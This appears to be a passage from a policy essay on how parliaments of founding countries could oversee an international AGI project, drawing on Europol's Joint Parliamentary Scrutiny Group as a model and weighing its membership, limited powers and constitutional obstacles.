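Parliamentary control in nine countries gives people elsewhere no say. Under MacAskill's draft, non-member countries in good standing would share 10 percent of the equity, half divided equally and half by population. They would also be promised that AI would not be used to violate their sovereignty. But the members would decide which countries were in good standing and would cut off the rest from AI-related trade.

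Stronger parliaments in the founding countries could even make outsiders worse off. A government might be willing to share more of the profits with poorer countries, but its parliament might refuse because the country's own voters had paid for the training runs. The Bundestag had a similar reason to put German taxpayers before Greek pensioners. The founders could at least let members of other parliaments attend meetings and question the people running the project.

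### A joint parliamentary group

Europol already answers to the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group, in which members of different parliaments sit together. The group's experience is relevant because Europol handles secret information and works across borders. *A Watchdog for Europe's Policemen* (Kreilinger, 2017) recounts that António Vitorino, a European commissioner, called in 2001 for the parliaments to exchange information on Europol, but they took 16 years to agree on the details. The group first met in October 2017.

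Each national parliament may send up to four members to Europol's Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group, and the European Parliament may send up to 16. The Bundestag argued for four so that it could include the opposition, while Sweden's parliament worried about the cost. The group can summon Europol's director and the chair of its management board, and it has a right to be consulted on Europol's long-term plans, according to the European Parliament's *Europol Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group*. It can also request documents.

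The group has no further powers. It has no control over Europol's budget, and it works in principle by consensus. The rules on access to classified information name the European Parliament, not the joint group. The group normally meets twice a year, although a third of the parliaments can call an urgent meeting.

The group held its eighteenth meeting in Nicosia in February 2026, according to the Dutch parliament's *Verslag van een interparlementaire conferentie* (2026). Regular meetings do not guarantee that members find out what matters. Europol used "shadow" databases for years without scrutiny from regulators, and some major flaws remained in 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *MEPs call for greater scrutiny of Europol following concerns over Shadow IT*. Members of parliament who meet twice a year are unlikely to discover a hidden system that full-time regulators have missed.

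A similar group for an AGI project would have 36 members if each of the nine founders sent four, and any three parliaments could call an urgent meeting. Members could question the project's director without going through their ministers, and compare what each minister had told parliament at home. They could also share technical staff with security clearances, whom a parliament such as New Zealand's would struggle to pay for alone. The speakers who set up Europol's group allowed for observer parliaments, and an AGI group could admit parliaments from countries outside the project in the same way.

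The group would be a useful addition to national control but a poor replacement for it. Any one delegation could block an instruction to a minister if the group kept to consensus, and Congress would have to accept that members from eight other countries could outvote its own if the group decided by majority. Germany might also have a constitutional problem. In the Lisbon case, the Federal Constitutional Court held that giving the European Parliament more powers could narrow but not close the gap between the EU's power and its citizens' democratic influence. Members of that parliament are directly elected to it, whereas the group's members would not be.
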